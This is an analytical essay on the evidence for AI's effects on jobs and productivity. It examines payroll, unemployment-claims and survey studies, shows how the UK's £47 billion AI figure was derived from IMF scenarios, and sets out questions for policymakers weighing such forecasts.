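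Jobs data are more plentiful than productivity data, and researchers can split them by occupation to see whether exposed occupations have fared differently from the rest.

The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated in August 2026. They used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by GPT-4's beta scores. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

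Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from employment growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that employment fell by 19%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Several details fit an AI explanation. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Claude users tend to hand tasks over to it, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later.

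The researchers also list details that don't fit as well. The gap shrinks when they control for education. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The pattern is also stronger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, not causal. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version, argue that the AI explanation is wrong.

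*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. In exposed groups, that chance began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and then levelled off.

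Frank and colleagues also find that exposure seems to have a large effect on unemployment after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 if the model ignores interest rates. The ChatGPT effect is no longer significant once they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, which began rising in March 2022. They mention other possible causes, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software and a 2022 tax change that made developers more expensive, but don't try to choose among them.

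The AI explanation is weaker for 2022 and 2023 than for the later years. Interest rates were high throughout the period in which chatbots spread, so a statistical model will struggle to separate their effects. Unemployment claims also miss people who never got a first job, and the payroll study finds the harm in that group. Frank and colleagues use 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to study new graduates, and find that the classes of 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT. But those job records stop in December 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since, long after interest rates peaked. Something other than AI probably started the decline, though AI may well have prolonged it.

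Some published effects are implausibly large. Lund and colleagues summarise a study by Dominski and Lee in which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure goes with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 points. If the most exposed fifth of jobs scored just 20 points above average, this would imply that its employment trails by 11 to 17 points. In the payroll data it trails by about two. The two studies use different exposure scores, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

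For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used AI, instead of relying on exposure scores, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers whose employers didn't, and found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. According to Frank and colleagues, a second wave of the survey found that almost everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots used them, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. In *Productivity paradox* (2025), Pethokoukis saw the early Danish results as the usual pattern for a new technology and a reason for optimism, but they are equally consistent with a technology that only ever saves people a little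 time.

### Why a jobs result can't confirm a GDP forecast

Suppose the payroll study is right and AI did cause the gap. It would still provide very little support for any particular GDP figure.

The same time saving can raise or lower employment. Suppose AI cuts the time per call by 20% at a call centre whose only cost is labour, and the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. The effect on jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises for each 1% cut in price.

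| Price elasticity of demand | Calls handled | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 12% | Down 11% |
| 1 | Up 25% | No change |
| 2 | Up 56% | Up 25% |

Hulten's theorem gives the same gain in all three cases, 20% of the call centre's original cost. A researcher with only the jobs data would conclude that AI cut jobs, had no effect on them, or added them, depending on the case. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about demand in a footnote.

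Jobs data also can't test the scale of the exposure scores. If a forecaster doubled every score, the GDP forecast would double, but a regression of employment on the scores would fit exactly as well, with a coefficient half the size. So even a strong relationship between exposure and jobs is evidence about how occupations rank, but not about the exposed share of wages. It also doesn't test the feasibility share or the task-level saving. The relationship can also change with the model that rated the tasks or the platform that supplied the usage records.

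Comparisons between occupations also miss any effect that all of them share. If AI raised everyone's output by 2%, it would create no difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

Finally, a large effect on one group can have little effect on the economy. If young people in exposed jobs used to earn 2% of all wages, and firms now produce the same output without the missing 19% of them, firms save 0.38% of the wage bill. With a labour share of 0.6, TFP rises by 0.23%, or about 0.06 points a year since late 2022, which happens to be almost exactly Acemoglu's rate. The 2% is invented, and the calculation leaves out any time AI saves for the people who kept their jobs. Even so, the 19% is not evidence that the large GDP forecasts are coming true.

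Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes exposure scores as conjecture, not measurement, and warns policymakers that most studies linking them to employment can't separate AI's effect from everything else in the economy. It cites a tracker of Californian unemployment claims that shows increases among some highly exposed workers, but also the Yale Budget Lab, which finds no evidence of an effect on US employment or wages.

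### Asking workers and firms

Economists can also estimate an aggregate effect without exposure scores, by asking people how much time AI saves them. Bick, Blandin and the economist David Deming have done this in their quarterly survey of US workers. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, they reported savings equal to 1.6% of all work hours, including those of people who don't use AI. They calculated that this could have raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's launch, or nearly half a point a year.

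The result is similar with the newer figure for hours. By May 2026 workers were using generative AI in 6.3% of their hours. Frank and colleagues cite field studies that found output gains of 15% to 30%. If AI raises output by that much in those hours, total output is 0.9% to 1.9% higher. Since 2022, productivity has grown about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than its pre-pandemic rate, which adds up to almost 4% by spring 2026. AI could explain at most a quarter to a half of that pickup.

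*The Economist* did a similar calculation for a single year, in an article republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. It estimated 0.25 to 0.5 points of productivity growth, but called this "almost certainly too generous" because some workers will slack off or turn out poor work that others have to fix. If people take half of the saved time as rest, as the Korean survey suggests they might, the range falls to 0.13 to 0.25 points, close to the forecasts of Acemoglu and Arnon.

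These calculations aren't independent, since they depend on largely the same surveys and trials. They also rely on people's own estimates of the time they save, which were badly wrong in METR's first trial. Still, they are the best evidence available on the size of the effect, because they are in the right units and don't require guesses about exposure or feasibility. For now, they suggest a yearly gain well below one percentage point. But a single year of rapid adoption is a poor guide to a ten-year average, and the tools are still improving quickly.

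Firms report smaller gains from AI than their workers do. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three, or about half a point a year. Executives may not notice the time their staff save, particularly if staff use it for themselves. Companies are more positive about AI when they speak to investors. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that they increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity on earnings calls, although the effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Executives have an incentive to credit AI for good results on these calls, because what they say can affect the share price.

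### Two older forecasts

Task-based ratings have made large predictions before, and enough time has passed to see how two of them turned out.

In the 2013 working paper that preceded their 2017 article, Frey and Osborne made their famous estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk. They meant that these jobs were in occupations with an estimated probability above 0.7 of being automatable "perhaps over the next decade or two". They were estimating what machines could do, not how many jobs would vanish, though many readers missed the distinction.

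If employers had automated 47% of work over twenty years, the remaining 53% of hours would have produced the same output. That alone would add about 3.2% a year to labour productivity. Actual growth from all causes was 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year since 2022, and American employers now have over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. The twenty years don't end until 2033, but 47% looks far too high as a guide to what happened.

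The ranking of jobs by risk did better. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), Georgieff and Milanez of the OECD studied 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using a later risk score in the same tradition. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. Lund and colleagues describe a combined measure that includes Frey and Osborne's own scores and explains about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations.

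In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the economist Alan Blinder similarly rated more than 800 occupations by how easily someone abroad could do the work. He concluded that 22% to 29% of US jobs were already potentially offshorable or would be within a decade or two, but said explicitly that he was not estimating how many would leave.

In 2019 *The New York Times* reported a check of Blinder's ratings by another economist, Adam Ozimek. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable and for which Ozimek had data, 15 had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, with a net loss of under 200,000. The next tier down had added more than 1.5 million. The order was roughly right, since the most offshorable group did worst, but treating the 22% to 29% as a forecast of losses would have been wrong by millions of jobs. Ozimek found that many of the jobs had become remote, as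 Blinder's ratings implied they could, but that the people doing them were mostly working from home in the United States.

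## What policymakers can use these figures for

Governments already quote such forecasts to support their policies. In January 2025 the UK government announced that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the country, and cited the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

### Where the £47 billion comes from

The figure goes back to Cazzaniga and colleagues' *Gen-AI* (2024), an IMF staff paper that models the UK economy under three scenarios. All three assume that firms adopt AI at "its maximum potential" and that labour's share of income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. The most favourable scenario also assumes that AI raises workers' productivity. Cazzaniga and colleagues set this boost to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, which is near the bottom of the range in the studies of firms they cite. Output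 ends up 16% higher, mostly within the first decade, which is about 1.5% a year and so more or less the extra productivity growth they assumed.

The paper uses exposure scores (Felten, Raj and Seamans's AIOE) only to work out which workers gain or lose. It calculates the total from the history of the labour share and the assumed boost.

Three months later, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2024) presented two of the scenarios and described UK productivity gains as "expected to range from 0.9 to 1.5 percent a year". These rates match output gains of almost 10% and 16% over ten years. Both ends of the range assume full adoption, but the *Outlook*'s summary of the model leaves this out, so the range looks like one of uncertainty. The *Outlook* had turned a conditional scenario into an expectation before any politician quoted it. Bloomberg's *IMF Expects UK Economy to Be Big Growth Winner From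 AI Boom* (2024) then reported it as a prediction.

The British government at first restored some of the caution. Its July 2024 announcement, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, gave the gain as "up to 1.5 percent annually" and warned that it depended on adoption and could be gradual. A ministerial statement to Parliament used the same wording. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* repeated the 1.5 percent figure and called the timing of the gain highly uncertain.

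In January 2025, the UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* left out the warning about timing. It kept the condition that the country fully embraces AI, and added the £47 billion figure without explaining the calculation. Raconteur's *What's in the UK's AI action plan* then dropped "as much as" and "fully embraced" from its account of the IMF estimate, but correctly attributed the £47 billion to ministers rather than the IMF.

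### What the pounds measure

The £47 billion is most likely the average amount AI would add to GDP each year, on top of the gains from previous years. UK GDP is roughly £2.9 trillion, and growth of 1.5% a year for ten years would raise it by about £466 billion, or £47 billion a year on average. If so, GDP in the tenth year would be about £470 billion higher than without AI, ten times what a reader would expect from a flat benefit of £47 billion a year.

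Two other British figures are based on different conventions. *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), which the think tank IPPR published on the day of the government's announcement, repeats IPPR's range, from eight million lost jobs and no GDP gain to no lost jobs and a gain of up to £306 billion a year. *The UK's £1 trillion AI opportunity*, by the consultancy BCG, estimates that AI will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and sums the extra GDP over the whole decade to get £400 billion to £1 trillion.

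| Top figure | What it counts | Extra GDP in year ten | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, £47 billion a year | Average yearly addition | About £470 billion | 1.5 |
| IPPR, £306 billion a year | Yearly gain once AI has had its effect | £306 billion | 1.0, if it takes ten years |
| BCG, £1 trillion | Sum of ten years' gains | About £240 billion | 0.8 |

The largest headline belongs to the smallest forecast, and the smallest headline to the largest.

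*Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), a later IMF paper, cites an estimate that AI will raise UK total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The earlier 1.5% figure was for output, so the newer estimate is not a cut. In the 2024 scenario, TFP rises by almost 4% in total, or about 0.4% a year, which is within the newer range. The usual multiplier of 1.5 for extra investment would turn that 4% into 6% more output. The 2024 model produces 16% because it also assumes that machines take over a larger part of production.

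The £47 billion is easy to confuse with another British estimate, £45 billion a year, which concerns the public sector rather than GDP. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) cited that estimate, from a government review of digital services, when asked about AI's effect on public spending. The method behind it was unclear enough that a minister wrote a letter about it, which makes up the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* (2025).

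### The number each decision needs

Policymakers can use exposure scores to decide which occupations to watch for disruption, because the scores are most reliable for ranking occupations. Equitable Growth accepts that they can help target government support until better data are available, and the ILO recommends using them as early warnings, alongside data on actual employment, wages and job moves.

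The choice of score still matters. The ILO reports that wages have a correlation of −0.56 with Frey and Osborne's scores and +0.42 with the 2023 ratings, so a ministry would start with low-paid jobs if it used the former and well-paid jobs if it used the latter. The 2023 ratings are the better choice for chatbots. The ILO also points out that people who lose exposed jobs will compete for similar ones, so if accountants lose work, auditors may be affected too, whatever their own score.

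Policymakers also can't tell from exposure alone which workers most need help. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Manning and others that combines exposure with workers' ability to cope, measured by things like savings, transferable skills and age. Highly exposed workers tend to be better able to cope, and many are well placed to find other work. But the study also finds pockets of exposed workers who are poorly placed to do so, and these are the workers for policymakers to look for.

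To decide how large a retraining fund should be, policymakers need an estimate of the absolute number of people who will have to change occupation. Neither exposure scores nor a GDP forecast provides one. In two of the IMF's three scenarios, national income rises by almost 10%, yet in one of them low-income workers end up 2% worse off while those at the top gain almost 8%.

To forecast tax revenue, a budget office needs growth rates for specific years. Suppose taxes take 35% of a £2.9 trillion GDP. A boost of 1.5 points a year that starts now would bring in about £78 billion extra in the fifth year, while one that starts five years from now would bring in nothing by then. The IMF's estimate of 1.5 points a year covers the ten years "after AI adoption", with no calendar date. Arnon's forecast suits a budget office better because it gives AI's contribution year by year.

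Tax revenue also depends on who receives the extra income. If the labour share starts at 60%, the IMF's 16% rise in output and 5.5-point fall in the labour share would raise wages by about 5% and capital income by 32%. If the state taxes wages at 35% and capital income at 20%, its revenue would rise by 13%, less than output, because a larger share of income would be taxed at the lower rate.

The UK's official forecaster is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). When an MP asked whether the Treasury had modelled AI's fiscal effects, the minister Emma Reynolds pointed to the OBR and its long-run assumption about productivity growth (*Economic Situation*, 2025). If such an assumption extrapolates from past growth, it already includes the effect of computers and the internet, and so some allowance for the next technology. Officials who add an AI gain on top may therefore count part of it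 twice.

To decide whether to spend public money on AI, policymakers need an estimate of the gain that the spending would cause, compared with what the same money would do elsewhere. The £47 billion is the difference between a Britain that fully adopts AI and a Britain that has none. Most of that difference would presumably arise without a government programme, as firms buy the tools themselves.

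In the clerks-and-builders economy, where people use AI in half of exposed work and GDP rises by 3.9%, a programme that raises use from 50% to 55% adds 0.4%. The programme's sponsors can claim at most that tenth of the total gain, before subtracting the cost. The Tony Blair Institute presents the IMF's 1.5 points alongside a package of other reforms that could add up to 0.5 points a year. The 1.5 points are what AI would add if everyone used it, not what a policy would add, so the comparison doesn't show that AI is the better investment by three to one.

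Bellon and colleagues come closer to the right comparison. In their model of the UK, halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of AI skills would together raise the output gain from AI by two-thirds. The increase is still proportional to the baseline, so if the two-thirds figure holds throughout the 0.1–0.5% range, the policies would add five times as much output at the top as at the bottom. The result also leaves out the cost of training people and loosening the rules. The British government knew less about costs than its headline savings suggest. In July 2025 the minister Darren Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that the Treasury had made no central assessment of the costs and savings of adopting AI across public services.

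### A choice that holds and a choice that flips

Suppose the clerks-and-builders economy has 400,000 clerks and 600,000 builders. As before, half of the clerks' work and a tenth of the builders' is exposed. The government has to decide which group to survey every quarter for early signs of trouble, and whether to build a new college to retrain clerks. Building the college costs less than paying for places at existing colleges only if at least 20,000 clerks need retraining over ten years.

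| Case | Exposed work in which people use AI | Time saved | Clerks' hours saved | Builders' hours saved | Clerks no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 14% | 1.75% | 0.35% | 7,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 30,000 |
| High | 50% | 80% | 20% | 4% | 80,000 |

The government should survey the clerks. Their estimated saving is five times the builders' whatever rates of use and time saved are assumed, as long as the same rates apply to both groups. If the raters were wrong and a fifth of builders' work is exposed, rather than a tenth, the ratio falls to 2.5, which still favors surveying the clerks. The choice would change only if builders took up AI far more readily than clerks. That is worth checking, because American clerical workers have high exposure but low use, though a survey can be redirected at little cost.

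The college is well worth its cost in the middle and high cases, but not in the low case. Better exposure ratings alone wouldn't settle whether the college is worthwhile, because the low and high cases use the same ratings. Even the middle case assumes that customers want no more clerical work when it gets cheaper.

Without relying on the forecast, the government could pay for places at existing colleges now and build the college only if more than 2,000 clerks a year ask to retrain, the rate that reaches 20,000 in a decade. This is roughly what Lund and colleagues recommend, which is to plan for several scenarios with agreed triggers so that a policy can still work if a forecast is wrong. Nobody would have to prove that AI was responsible, and a clerk who lost a job for some other reason may need a course just as much. The drawback is that a college takes time to build, and on an S-shaped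 adoption curve the trigger may come only a year or two before the largest wave of job losses.

### Discipline, ranges and complacency

Officials who reject the 0.66% that Acemoglu's simple multiplication produced can still use it in reverse, to work out how much AI use a promised gain in output would require. If someone promises 16% more output within ten years, AI would have to cut labour costs by about 16%, assuming full investment. People would have to use it in 59% of all paid work, measured by wages, if it saves 27% on each task, or in 20% if it saves 80%. In May 2026, American workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their hours. The IMF's model works differently, but its readers can still ask whether a forecast depends on wide use of AI or on large savings per task.

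An official who sees a forecast of "less than 1%" may conclude that there is no need to prepare for AI. But Bellon and colleagues report that published estimates of the TFP gain over a decade range from below 1% to 35%, and they think current estimates could prove conservative because AI may speed up innovation. A small effect on GDP could also coincide with a large effect on some workers, if AI is behind the employment gap among young people in exposed jobs. These points don't show that the high forecasts are right, but they do make a low forecast a poor reason to cut back the employment services people would need if it were wrong.

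In IZA World of Labor, Yin recommends that researchers publish the range of plausible estimates and that governments not set reskilling priorities on one model's ratings. Choosing the latest model isn't enough, since the Financial Times notes that of the four models Yin tested, the oldest, GPT-4, gave the ratings that best match recorded AI use. Equitable Growth wants the methods and limits stated with the scores, and eventually data that measure AI's effects directly. Lund and colleagues would add other evidence, including workers' own reports, which provide information about adoption that is missing from the rubrics. They cite a study in which 1,500 workers helped to assess 844 tasks, some of which AI could do but workers did not want to hand over.

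These rules are sensible for rankings, but for levels, a range that reflects the uncertainty may be too wide to use. Mean exposure varies 3.6-fold between raters, the vision estimates of the feasibility share run from 11% to 88%, and the savings in the literature run from 17% to 80%. Multiplying the extremes gives a range of more than a hundredfold. The inputs are very unlikely to all be at their extremes, but a panel of raters narrows only the first of the three. The college example shows a way around this, because the government only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below 20,000, and it can look for evidence on that.

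### Questions to put to a figure

Most of these follow the steps of the chain, and the £47 billion shows what the answers can look like.

1. *Task list:* Which country's jobs does the forecast describe, and as of when? The IMF used British incomes, but the AIOE scores rest on American descriptions of jobs.
2. *Exposure rating:* Who or what rated the work, and does the total depend on the ratings? For the £47 billion it doesn't, so better ratings would not improve it.
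3. *Weighting:* Is the exposed share a share of wages, or of tasks, jobs or hours?
4. *Feasibility and adoption:* How much of the exposed work does the forecaster expect people to do with AI, and by what date? Has an earlier step already made a deduction for the same obstacle? The IMF assumed maximum adoption.
5. *Task-level saving:* Did anyone measure it, on what work and with which tools, and does it include time spent checking? The 1.5 points are an assumption based on studies of whole firms.
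6. *Aggregation:* What happens to the total if slow tasks hold back the fast ones, or if workers take some of the saved time as rest?
7. *Conversion to GDP:* Is the result TFP, labour productivity or output? Is it a yearly addition, a lasting gain or a ten-year sum, and in which year does it start? The announcement of the £47 billion leaves the reader to work out most of this.
8. *The decision itself:* What is the gain compared with, and would the choice change if the figure were half as large, or twice?
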